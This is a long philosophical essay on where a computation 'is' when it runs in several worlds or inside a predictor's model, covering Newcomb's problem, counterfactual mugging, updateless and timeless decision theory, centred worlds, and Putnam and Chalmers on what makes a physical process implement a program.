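# Self-location for computations that run in several worlds or inside a predictor's model

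## What is being asked when we ask where a computation is?

Self-location, in philosophy, concerns beliefs about who, where and when one is. Most of its examples involve people, such as an amnesiac lost in a library. Computations raise the same questions more starkly, because one program can run in several places. It can run on two machines, in two possible worlds, or both in an agent who faces a choice and in a predictor of that choice. A program that can reason about its own situation can wonder which of these places it is in. This matters to decision theory, the study of rational choice, because on some accounts the right choice depends on the answer.

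Newcomb's problem brings these issues together. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

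Nozick's story leaves open how the predictor does it. Suppose it simply runs the agent's own decision procedure and looks at the answer. Then the whole situation fits into a few lines of code, as Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, showed. Here is a version with his structure, in which S is the agent's program:

```
def world():
    forecast = S()                    # call 1: inside the predictor
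    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one" else 0
    choice = S()                      # call 2: in the room with the boxes
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

This is a world program, a program that describes a whole world and calls the agent's program as a subroutine (a smaller program whose output the larger one uses). S is deterministic and takes no input, so both calls run the same steps and return the same answer.

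Suppose one of those steps amounts to the thought "I am in a room with two boxes". The step happens twice, so which of the two calls does "I" refer to? One commenter on Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), a follow-up to Slepnev's post, described the first call as made on the predictor's behalf and the second "for real". Most people would probably say the same, but the labels in the code above are for human readers, and S can't see them from the inside. Even if S reads the source code of the entire world, it learns only that there are two calls.

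### A program and its runs

The question is confusing partly because "computation" can mean either an abstract procedure or a particular run of it. The novel *Middlemarch* and its copies differ in the same way. We can sensibly ask where a copy is, and the answer might be a desk in Leeds or a warehouse. Asking where *Middlemarch* is makes much less sense, unless the speaker has a particular copy in mind. If George Eliot had written a different last chapter, every copy would end differently, but tearing the last chapter out of one copy doesn't change the novel.

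Roughly, a program is an abstract procedure that maps inputs to outputs, and a run is one concrete execution of it at a place and time. The example has one program, S, and two runs. Unplugging the predictor's machine would stop only one run, but if S gave a different answer, both runs would give it. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, bases a theory of choice on this second fact. If S returns a particular output for a given input, every program that calls S with that input receives that output. Dai treats the physical universe as one such program, a very large one that contains S.

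The novel example also helps clarify what "I" means. Suppose every copy of *Middlemarch* contained the sentence "This copy is in Leeds". That sentence would be true in some copies and false in others. Likewise, in S, the thought "I am in a room with two boxes" is false in the first run and true in the second. If "I" means the run, each run refers to itself, and neither run's location is mysterious. If "I" means the program, it is in both places or in neither, as the novel is. The remaining puzzle is the situation of a run that understands all of this but still can't tell which run it is.

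Some writers draw the boundaries of the agent elsewhere. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post on Newcomb's problem, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a good enough predictor already contains you. Nesov is more radical: "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", and part of its work is to find out where its decision makes a difference.

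Nesov supports this with a variant of the program in which the predictor never calls S. Instead, it calls another program that returns the same output as S but need not resemble it in any other way, since many different programs can compute the same function. Someone counting calls to S would now find only the one in the room, even though the forecast matches S's answer as reliably as before. Nesov concludes that the agent should work out what depends on its decision, rather than read this off from the places where its name appears in the code. The word "run" does not settle whether the other program is also a run of S.

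### Knowing the world and not knowing which one you are

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines its subject as beliefs about one's position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself. In the best-known example, from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, until he realizes that the torn sack is his own. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stops to fix the sack only when he comes to believe that *he* is making it.

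Perry's amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know who or where he is, because he doesn't know that the biography is about him or that the library described is the one he is in.

David Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth about the world they live in. One throws manna from the tallest mountain, and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest. Neither knows which of the two he is. If this is possible, then knowing every truth about a world is not always enough to know which of its inhabitants you are.

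S is in much the same position as Lewis's gods. In Slepnev's set-up the agent can read the source code of the world and of itself, and he remarks that this leaves no uncertainty anywhere. That is true of the world. It is not true of the arrow on the map, since a run of S that has studied every line of code has still not found out whether it is call 1 or call 2. (Slepnev's agent has no use for that information, for reasons that come up below.)

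Lewis proposed a way to write such beliefs down. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time in it, usually written as a triple of world, time and individual. The two runs of S correspond to two centred worlds:

- the world *w*, the time of the forecast, and the process inside the predictor;
- the same world *w*, the time of the choice, and the process in the room.

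A self-locating belief can rule out one of these centres without ruling out the other, whereas an ordinary belief rules out whole worlds. "Location" here covers more than place and time. Perry's shopper could have known exactly which aisle he was in without knowing that he was the one with the torn sack.

There are alternatives to Lewis's device. Perry held that people believe ordinary propositions, and that the difference lies in the mental state through which they believe them. On Robert Stalnaker's account, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it, self-locating information is information about the world, specifically about which individual has which haecceity, the property of being that very individual. If Stalnaker is right, Lewis's gods don't know some facts about their world. Centred worlds are still a useful way to keep track of the candidates, whichever account is right.

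### Pure and superficial cases

Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of uncertainty about location. The uncertainty is pure when all the centred worlds that the agent can't tell apart lie in the same possible world, and superficial when each lies in a different one.

Someone who wakes without a clock and wonders whether it is six or eight is only superficially uncertain about her own position in time. In any given possible world she wakes at exactly one time that morning, so "it is six" and "it is eight" are true in different worlds. Her biology determines which of those worlds is actual. Somebody else who knew her sleeping habits could state the question without the word "I" and assign the same probabilities.

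Adlam's shorter companion essay, *Questioning Self-Location*, gives a pure case of self-location. Somebody puts you to sleep, makes seven duplicates of you, dyes each one's hair a different colour of the rainbow and destroys the original. Each duplicate wakes up not knowing its hair colour. All seven are in one world, and an outsider who knows everything about that world has nothing left to wonder about. No process placed you in one of the seven bodies. The only remaining question is "Which of these am I?", which only a duplicate can ask.

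A small detail can change which of the two kinds of uncertainty a case involves. In another of Adlam's examples, there are two copies of a person, one with blue hair and one with green, and one of the dyes makes the eyes sting. The copy with sore eyes doesn't know which dye stings. The description "the copy with sore eyes" picks her out without saying what colour her hair is. Whether that copy has blue hair is a question about what the world is like, so her uncertainty is superficial.

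The same test applies to S. In the program as written, the two runs have identical inputs and S knows the whole world program, so its uncertainty is purely self-locating. Suppose instead that the predictor's run receives a faint extra signal, and S doesn't know which of the two runs gets it. If S notices the signal, it can ask where the run with the signal is, which an outsider could also ask.

Some cases are mixed. If a coin toss decided whether the predictor runs S at all, the candidates would be spread over two worlds, with two of them in the same one. Adlam sets mixed cases aside to argue that no way of dividing credence (degree of belief) in pure cases is rationally compelling. Whether or not that argument works, the distinction between pure and superficial cases comes with a warning that seems sound. Nearly all the self-locating uncertainty people meet in daily life is superficial,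 so intuitions formed by reading clocks and maps may be poor guides to cases with duplicates and predictors.

### One box or two

The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are these:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that would cause the best expected result. The forecast has already been made, so nothing the agent does now can change it. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This holds for every value of *p*, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

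Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. The act counts as evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is right with probability *q* whichever act the agent performs, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is worth more when *q* exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance, so an agent following EDT takes one box.

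A third way to judge the problem is to ask which policy the agent would have wanted before facing it. A policy is a rule that fixes an act, or a probability for each act, for every situation the agent may face. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected result, judged from that earlier standpoint. In the two-call program, the world returns $1,000,000 if S returns "one" and $1,000 if S returns "two", so the best policy is to take one box. The other two cells of the table, $0 and $1,001,000, would require two runs of the same deterministic program to return different outputs.

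Causal theorists know that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even someone who takes one box and finds the million would have done better by taking both. They can also grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) makes the same point with an agent who can bind himself irrevocably before the predictor examines him. Resolving to take only one box would cause the predictor to fill it, so by causal decision theory's own standard he should make that resolution.

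This concession depends on timing, though. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that a predictor might work from the agent's DNA, observed at birth. No resolution made after birth could then affect the forecast, so CDT would recommend two-boxing at any later point. They therefore measure ex ante optimality as EDT does, by what the agent can expect given each policy.

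### Three questions in one

"Where is this computation?" can be a metaphysical question about whether there is a fact about its location and, if so, what makes it a fact. It can also be an epistemic question about what credence a run should give to each place it might be in, or a practical question about what the agent should do when it can't tell where it is. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others.

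Suppose each run of S has a definite location, and an outside observer could list both runs, one in the predictor and one in the room. The list alone doesn't determine what credence a run should give to being the one in the predictor. An even split looks natural, but it requires a further principle.

Credences don't determine choices by themselves either. If an agent is certain that it is in the room with the boxes, it should take both according to CDT but only one according to EDT.

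An agent can even choose without any credence about its location. Slepnev's agent searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if S returns this, the world returns that". It then gives the answer tied to the largest payoff. In Newcomb's problem it easily proves that "one" goes with $1,000,000 and "two" with $1,000, so it takes one box without ever estimating the chance that it is call 1.

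*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a post from November 2010, turns this into general advice. Updateless decision theory (UDT), Dai's proposal, has the agent choose the output that is best over all the worlds it cares about, without first conditioning on which world it is in. Such an agent can act as if there were no fact about which copy it is: "You're all your copies at once." There may well be such a fact, but the agent doesn't need it to decide.

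A causal reasoner's choice can depend on where it thinks it is. Cooper and colleagues discuss the suggestion that an agent who gives enough credence to being the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box, since its choice might cause the box to be filled. An agent who is sure it is in the room with the real boxes has no such reason, so under causal decision theory (CDT) it still takes both.

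## If a program runs in several worlds, is there a fact about which one it is in?

People who disagree about this usually disagree about what the agent is. On the run view, the agent is one execution of the program, which happens in one world at one place and time. There is therefore a fact about which world the agent is in, though the agent may have no way to discover it. On the program view, the agent is the procedure. Every world where the procedure runs contains the agent, so "which world am I in?" has no single answer, just as a novel with many copies has no single location.

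The run view is closer to common sense, and it is especially compelling when only one of the worlds is real. Suppose a coin landed heads, and S would have received the same input if it had landed tails. The obvious answer is that S is in the heads world and doesn't know it. The tails world is merely possible, so no machine is running there. Anyone who holds that S is in both worlds has to treat merely possible worlds as being like the real one in some respects. Dai's theory of choice offers one way to do that.

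### Dai's proposal

*Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its source code S and a bit string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y. Telling it to choose Y by running S doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

Dai distinguishes two kinds of consequences of S returning Y on input X rather than some alternative Z. The computational consequences occur in programs that call S on X, since these receive Y instead of Z. The logical consequences also occur in programs that never call S, as in Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem. A program P′ may instead call an equivalent program S′, and the choice of Y then determines what S′ returns. S′ can also match S only partly. It might return just the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs.

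Partial matches are awkward for anyone who wants a list of the places where the agent is. If the agent is a particular piece of code, it is absent from P′. If it is the function that the code computes, it is present there. If S′ returns only the first bit, it's hard to say whether the agent is there at all, though its choice still matters to what happens. Dai doesn't have to settle this, because his procedure never uses the agent's location:

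1. The designer gives S a list of world programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ that it is to care about.
2. The designer also gives S a utility function U over vectors of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a record of how P1 runs, E2 of how P2 runs, and so on.
3. When an input X arrives, S considers each possible output Y. A subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" gives a probability to each vector of histories, on the supposition that S returns Y on X.
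4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement from 2011, writes the quantity that S maximizes as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where E ranges over the vectors of histories and M is the mathematical intuition. No term in this formula stands for the world the agent is in. M concerns how the programs would run, and the importance of each world is part of U. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, Dai notes, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility for each program's history can represent them. The number attached to P1 looks like a credence that P1 is the real world. In this framework it can equally be a measure of how much the agent cares about P1.

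In the theory's treatment of the coin, an agent can care how the tails program runs without believing that anything real runs that way. Dai goes much further and suggests the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse as a default setting. In that multiverse, every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai adds that an agent might have preferences about mathematical structures directly, in which case they needn't exist physically.

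Dai acknowledges that his proposed design has two large gaps. The mathematical intuition is meant to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical facts, but nobody had a general account of how to do this. Nor did anyone know how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs.

Location does matter in one way, through X, because S can respond differently to different inputs. Suppose one run is told that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and each gets $10 only if their answers differ. Each run then knows exactly where it is but still doesn't know what to answer, since the right answer for number 1 depends on what number 2 returns. Dai later revised the theory, and McAllister also presents the revised version, UDT1.1. In UDT1.1, the agent first picks the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then looks up its own input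 in that mapping. A mapping that sends 1 to "A" and 2 to "B" wins both prizes, so an agent that selects it doesn't need to guess what the other run will do.

### Paying in one world for a reward in another

Dai tries his theory on counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment with a reliable predictor called Omega and a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Here is his program with light edits:

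```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("heads") == "give $100":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
            balance += 10000
    return balance
```

The agent gives P("heads") and P("tails") a weight of one half each and values money linearly. Suppose the prediction is always right. If S pays, the balance is $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the balance is $100 either way, so S should pay. If the prediction is instead right with probability *q* whatever S does, paying gives an average of 50 + 5,000*q* dollars and refusing gives 5,100 − 5,000*q*, so paying is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.505.

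Whether S is "in" the tails world depends on how Omega_Predict works, which Dai doesn't specify. If Omega_Predict executes S on the input "heads", then S receives that input in both worlds, and a run that receives it could be part of the prediction in the tails world. If Omega makes its forecast some other way, such as by proving a theorem about S, then S receives "heads" only when the coin lands heads, so the input shows which world the run is in.

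The second version is hard for the run view because the run already knows which world it is in. If it pays, it loses $100, and the $10,000 goes to a world that, from its point of view, didn't happen. Under Dai's theory it should still pay, because its output settles what Omega predicts. Many people will find that absurd, and an agent who holds the run view can reasonably say that the money is gone. A defender of paying can answer that anyone asked before the toss would choose to be an agent who pays. Both are right about the payoffs, but they disagree about whether a run that knows it is in the heads world should still give weight to tails.

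### Learning without conditioning

Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to argue that an agent can learn even if it keeps caring about worlds its evidence has excluded. Before each draw, S receives the history of draws so far and outputs a probability that the next ball will be red. It earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The world program takes a number that fixes the order of the balls, so the agent cares about 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders.

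Take the moment after one red ball. Half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with red. Of these, 806,400 continue with another red ball and 1,008,000 with a white one. If S answers the history "red" with the probability *p*, the part of the total score that depends on *p* is

806,400 · log *p* + 1,008,000 · log(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 4/9. That is also what a Bayesian would say, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. The Bayesian gets there by setting the probability of every order that begins with white to zero and scaling up the rest. S does neither. The orders that begin with white never call S on the history "red", so its answer to that history makes no difference in them, and they drop out of the comparison by themselves.

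Worlds that never call S on a given input drop out of the sum only if their outcomes don't otherwise depend on what S returns for it. The tails world in counterfactual mugging may never call S on "heads", but it stays in the sum because its payout depends on what S returns for "heads". Dai's agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian unless its output affects the worlds a Bayesian would exclude.

The figure 4/9 can be correct on both views, but it means something different on each. On the run view, it is the credence of one run, which is in one order of the balls and doesn't know which. On the program view, S is in all 1,814,400 orders that begin with red, and 4/9 is the share of those orders in which the next ball is also red. The score doesn't favour either interpretation.

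### One node behind the act and the prediction

Dai's theory needs an account of how an output can make a difference to a prediction that it doesn't cause. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, offered one using causal graphs, which are diagrams whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows stand for causal influence. In such a graph, if neither of two events causes the other and you know the state of everything that influences both, learning about one should tell you nothing more about the other, unless you have also observed a joint effect of the two. For example, if copies of a letter you haven't read are sent to Mars and Venus, reading one copy tells you what is in the other, but if you have already read the original, it tells you nothing new.

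Now imagine that the two objects sent are calculators, both set to work out 123 × 456, and that you can inspect every physical detail of them before they leave Earth. If you haven't done the multiplication yourself, you will still learn what the Mars display shows when you see 56,088 on the Venus display. The displays are therefore correlated even after you know all their physical common causes. Yudkowsky concludes that a graph that satisfies the rule must have another node, for the result of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each display.

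The same reasoning applies to an agent that has read its own source code and the predictor's but hasn't yet decided. Its act and the prediction are still informative about each other, so their common parent must be the output of the agent's decision computation. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if its physical act were different and everything upstream of it stayed the same. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's proposal, the agent considers what would happen if the computation's logical output were different, and recalculates everything downstream of that node. Both the act and the prediction are downstream, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

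TDT holds fixed whatever lies upstream of the logical output, and Yudkowsky gives a small example to show why it has to. An agent has seven possible actions, and action number *i* is worth *i*. It has worked out that action 7 is worth 7, and it supposes that it takes action 6. Since it knows that it always takes the best action, it could infer that action 6 must be worth at least 7, which is false. TDT blocks this inference by cutting the output off from its logical parents.

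The logical node can matter even when an agent is quite sure of its location. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent dying of thirst in a desert and will take it to the city only if the driver expects to receive $100 on arrival. Once in the city, the agent knows where it is and that it has been saved. According to Yudkowsky, an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory would then keep the money, so a driver who can foresee this leaves such agents in the desert. An agent following TDT pays because, if its computation had returned "don't pay", the driver would have driven off.

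Yudkowsky later developed these ideas with Nate Soares under the name functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. The theory is simplest to understand as a search over programs. In the two-call version of Newcomb's problem, we can replace `S()` in both places with `policy()`, where `policy` can be any program. The agent tries each candidate policy and keeps the one for which the world program returns the most, which is a policy of taking one box. A causal reasoner, in effect, assumes a different world program, with an extra line just before the last one that overwrites `choice` and leaves `forecast` alone. Two-boxing would be best in that world. The causal reasoner and the proponent of FDT therefore disagree about which program correctly describes the agent's situation.

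The search is clear because whoever wrote `world` already did the hard part by deciding to put `policy()` in both places. In Nesov's variant, the predictor calls a different program with the same output, so swapping in a new policy changes the choice but not the forecast. In Dai's terms, the search captures computational consequences, and logical ones have to be added by hand. On the program view, the agent is wherever `policy` is called, so the restatement assumes an answer to the question of location and can't be an argument for one.

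### All the copies at once

Tomasik argues for the program view in a February 2015 update to *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. He says that for an agent that makes choices, "you" should mean the algorithm, not the machine that runs it. When you choose, every computer running the algorithm carries out the choice, so you are all of them at once. On this view, you are both real and simulated if copies of both kinds exist.

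Tomasik had earlier recommended spreading belief evenly over all the agents you can't distinguish from yourself. In the update, he withdraws that advice for identical copies because there is no longer anything to spread belief over. He grants that a particular chunk of matter is in one computer or another, and denies only that this matters to the algorithm. He and a defender of the run view can therefore agree on what machines exist and where they are, but they disagree about whether "I" refers to one of them.

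Tomasik's best example comes from cosmology. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, as 2.7 K. A large enough universe will also contain freak observers, minds formed by chance, that seem to see 2.7 K where the true figure is 3.1 K. On the run view, a scientist has to ask how likely she is to be one of the freaks. Tomasik replies that she is all of her copies, both ordinary and freak. He thinks she should act on 2.7 K because her ordinary copies can use the correct temperature, while the freak copies vanish almost at once and lose little by being wrong.

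This seems like good advice about what to do, but it is less satisfying to someone who wants to know what the temperature is. Tomasik acknowledges that he is rescuing science on prudential grounds, and a prudential reason to act as if the temperature is 2.7 K isn't evidence that it is.

An agent that identifies with all its copies may still be uncertain about its location, because it may not know which copies are its own. Tomasik imagines 100 computers that run algorithm A and two that run algorithm B, where neither algorithm can tell which one it is. He wonders whether an agent in this position should give even odds to being A or B, and then act as if it is A because A controls more machines, but he leaves the question open.

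### A universe that simulates itself

Copies of a program usually run side by side or in separate worlds. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, asks whether one copy could be inside a computer that the other is running. His main result, the self-simulation lemma, is precise but easy to overinterpret.

Wolpert models a universe as a computer together with everything outside it. The universe changes in discrete steps under a deterministic rule *g*. He assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can calculate *g*. He also assumes that the computer inside the universe can run any program, starting with only the program loaded and taking its data from the environment. He doesn't claim that our universe meets either condition. Given both, he proves that for any time Δ*t* there is a program that is certain to halt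 and output the state of the entire universe at Δ*t*, including the computer's own state. The same program works for every initial state of the environment.

This can look impossible. A computer that simulates its universe must simulate itself simulating its universe, and so on without end. The proof avoids the regress with Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s that lets a program work with its own code as if it had been given a copy. Applied to *g*, the theorem supplies a program *n*\* with

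T^{n\*}(w₀) = g(Δt, w₀, n\*).

The left side is what *n*\* outputs when it receives w₀, the initial state of the environment. The right side is the state, at Δ*t*, of the universe that started with w₀ outside the computer and *n*\* inside it. The computer avoids the regress because it delivers its description of the universe at Δ*t* some time after Δ*t* has passed.

Under this definition, a computer simulates a universe if it ends up with the right final state, however it gets there. In one of Wolpert's examples, which he describes as cheating, the computer stays blank until Δ*t* and then copies the state of its surroundings. The lemma alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the computer runs anyone's thoughts a second time. Wolpert also describes a computer that calculates a series of the universe's states, one after another, which is closer to what people imagine when they hear that we might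 be simulating ourselves.

Wolpert's remarks about identity go beyond his mathematics. He writes that all the nested instances of you are you, and that it is "meaningless to ask" which is the real one, but the lemma doesn't refer to persons or define when two of them are the same. He also states that he draws no distinction between real and simulated universes. He chose this when setting up the framework, so the framework can't have established it. Elsewhere he expresses the run view, on which there is a fact about which one we are but we can't find it out. He says that we might "be" either the people running the computer or the people inside it, and that no physical test could tell us which.

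The lemma is compatible with both, but it does show that a run and its simulation could be indistinguishable from within while clearly differing from outside. The simulation is a process in the run's computer and lags behind the run, and switching off that computer would end only the simulation.

### Why identify with the program?

The calculators on Mars and Venus share a logical node, but they are still two calculators in two places. Likewise, the fact that all runs of S return the same output doesn't establish that "I am S, and so I am wherever S runs." That is a further premise, and it needs its own argument.

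The payoffs in decision problems don't settle whether there is a fact about which world a program is in. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box get the million, but an evidential reasoner also takes one box while regarding itself as a single run whose act is evidence about the forecast. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the evidential reasoner does badly and an agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) does well. At most, this difference favours considering the logical consequences of a choice, which a single run can also do.

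Gary Drescher makes roughly this point in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. In the usual formulation of TDT, he writes, you view yourself as an abstract computation with one or more physical instances, and ask what you cause. In his alternative, you view yourself as one particular physical agent among those instances, and ask what would be true if your computation had a different output, here and everywhere else it runs. Drescher thinks these are two ways of expressing the same decision theory. If so, the theory's advice doesn't depend on the premise about identity, and its defenders can drop that premise.

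They still need to explain why a run should evaluate its act in this way. Drescher had suggested that an agent could choose among ways of reasoning by asking which leads to the best results. Yudkowsky replies that the outcome depends on which way of reasoning the agent starts with. A causal reasoner that reconsiders its methods at 7 a.m. will resolve to take one box only when the predictor examines it after 7 a.m., for the same reason as in the case of the predictor who reads DNA at birth. The resulting hybrid is stable, since no further change is an improvement by its own standards. Yudkowsky presents this as a difficulty for Drescher's criterion, but it is equally a difficulty for anyone who hopes to argue a causal reasoner into the full program view from premises it already accepts.

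I think only Tomasik's more modest claim survives, that it is useful to think of oneself as the algorithm when making choices. That is advice about how to deliberate, and it doesn't change which world each run is in.

### Wanting something for this run

Even as advice, the program view has trouble representing selfish preferences. Suppose two runs of S, with identical inputs, sit in separate rooms. If S returns "press", the run in room 1 gains $10 and the run in room 2 loses $4. Dai's utility function ranks complete histories, which record who gained and who lost. But a selfish run wants the $10 for itself, and no history records which of the two runs it is. Lewis's two gods face the same problem, though theirs concerns belief rather than desire.

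A designer can instead write a utility function that adds up what both runs receive, or one that counts only room 1. Adding the two gives +$6 for pressing. A selfish run that thinks it equally likely to be in either room expects +$3, so both favor pressing. They agree because each world has the same number of runs. When the numbers differ between worlds, the designer has to choose how much weight to give each run, and the selfish run has to decide how likely it is to be each one.

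In counterfactual mugging, selfish preferences conflict with Dai's design. A selfish run that hears "heads" cares about the balance in the heads world, where paying leaves it with $0 and refusing leaves it with $100. To capture this, the utility function U would have to put all its weight on heads when X is "heads" and all of it on tails when X is "tails". Dai's design doesn't allow this, because the designer fixes U before any input arrives. Dai earlier described translating preferences faithfully into this form as an open problem, and for preferences that change with the agent's location, there may be no faithful translation.

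One possible reply, from a comment under Dai's post, is that S should do whatever its creator would want. On receiving X, S works out what the creator would have entered for X in a lookup table covering every input, given enough time to fill one in. The creator writes the table before the coin lands and isn't any of the runs, so the entry for "heads" is "give $100". Another commenter nicknamed this "pass the buck" decision theory. It is a good answer for an artificial agent that exists to serve its designer's purposes, but it helps little when a person wakes up as one of two copies and wants the $10 for herself, because her wishes don't derive from a designer's.

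## What makes a physical process a run of a particular program?

The run view and the program view differ on what "I" refers to, but both assume that some physical processes run S and others don't. If there were no fact about which processes run S, there would be no fact about which worlds contain S, and neither view could be applied.

The assumption is easy to miss because most of the worlds discussed so far have been programs, and anyone can see where a program calls `S()`. A physical world has voltages and molecules instead of function calls, and it isn't obvious which of them make up a run of `S`.

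### The rock that counts to three

A natural answer is that a process runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states so that the states occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that by this standard every ordinary object runs every program. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

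A desk counter with one button and a light that shows A, B or C can illustrate the argument. Each press moves the light one place, from A to B, B to C, or C back to A. If nobody presses the button in a given second, the light stays where it is. The counter is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Someone starts it at A and presses the button in four of the next five seconds. A rock lies beside it, warming in the sun.

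| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button in the preceding second | – | press | press | no press | press | press |
| Counter | A | B | C | C | A | B |
| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |

The argument then goes like this:

1. The rock is in a different total physical state at each moment. Putnam thinks this is true of ordinary objects in general, because light and gravity from their changing surroundings keep reaching them.
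2. The natural answer puts no limit on which physical states we may group together. So let "A" mean "r1 or r5", let "B" mean "r2 or r6", and let "C" mean "r3 or r4".
3. Under these labels the rock passes through A, B, C, C, A and B, exactly as the counter does.
4. The order is no accident, since the laws of physics take the rock from r1 to r2 and so on.
5. The same recipe works for any finite history of any automaton, so the rock runs them all.

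A run of S is also a finite history, so under the recipe the rock counts as running S. In counterfactual mugging, S would then run in both the heads world and the tails world if each contains a rock. An agent in Newcomb's problem that wonders whether it is in the predictor or in the room would also have to consider whether it is in an ordinary object such as a rock.

Searle concluded that observers assign computation to physical processes, and that it isn't a feature of the physical world itself. He thought a tighter definition might well rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but that observers would still be choosing to treat some physical states as symbols.

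### What would have happened

David Chalmers's tighter definition, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), requires the match between process and program to cover what would have happened as well as what did. If nobody had pressed the button in the first second, the counter would have stayed at A, but the rock would still have gone to r2, a "B" state. The match also fails from other starting points. A press takes the counter from C to A, but a rock in r3 moves on to r4, another "C" state.

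The stricter test rules out the rock, but Chalmers noticed that a similar trick still works. We can replace the rock with a dial that has three positions and a paper tape that records whether the button was pressed in each second. We then label each combination of dial position and tape record with the state the counter would be in if it had started at that position and received those presses. With the dial at A and a tape that reads "press, press, no press", the label is C. Different presses would have left a different record, and its label would also have been right. The dial and tape therefore pass the stricter test, both for the counter and for every other three-state automaton with the same button.

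Chalmers traced the trouble to treating a program's state as a single, unstructured item. Real programs have variables, and a state is a combination of their values. He therefore also required that each part of the program's state correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that these parts affect one another as the program specifies. Suppose the counter stores its state as two bits, with A as 00, B as 01 and C as 10. When someone presses the button, the first bit takes the second bit's old value. The tape has no separate place for each bit. We could give each bit its own tape and dial, but then tampering with the second tape would not affect the first, whereas changing the counter's second bit should affect what its first bit becomes.

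This is a good reply to Putnam because it explains, without appealing to anyone's interpretation, why the rock doesn't run the counter. But it leaves some questions unanswered.

One problem is that a more elaborate version of the tape, given suitable labels, still satisfies all of Chalmers's conditions. Every second, each part copies down the complete record of both parts along with the button press, so its record contains everything the rule needs. The records at least double in length every second, so after 40 seconds each has more than a trillion entries. No rock does this, so the claim that every object runs every program fails. But the device never counts anything, because whoever works out the labels does the counting. A ban on complicated labels would exclude the device, but we would then have to say how complicated is too complicated.

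The other unresolved problem concerns parts that never do anything. S takes no input in the two-call version of Newcomb's problem, so it always follows the same steps. Suppose an engineer removes every component that S would need only if it took different steps. The same events still happen in the same order, yet by Chalmers's standard the stripped machine no longer runs S. It seems odd that whether S runs should depend on a component that never switches on. Tim Maudlin raised a similar worry about theories of consciousness in 1989.

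### Would the world look different?

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) ask whether the physical world would look different if the program's output were different, instead of matching states. The universe runs the program if the world would look completely different, but there is no reason to think it does if the world would look the same, and there are degrees in between. Kosoy explains the idea in roughly these words in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

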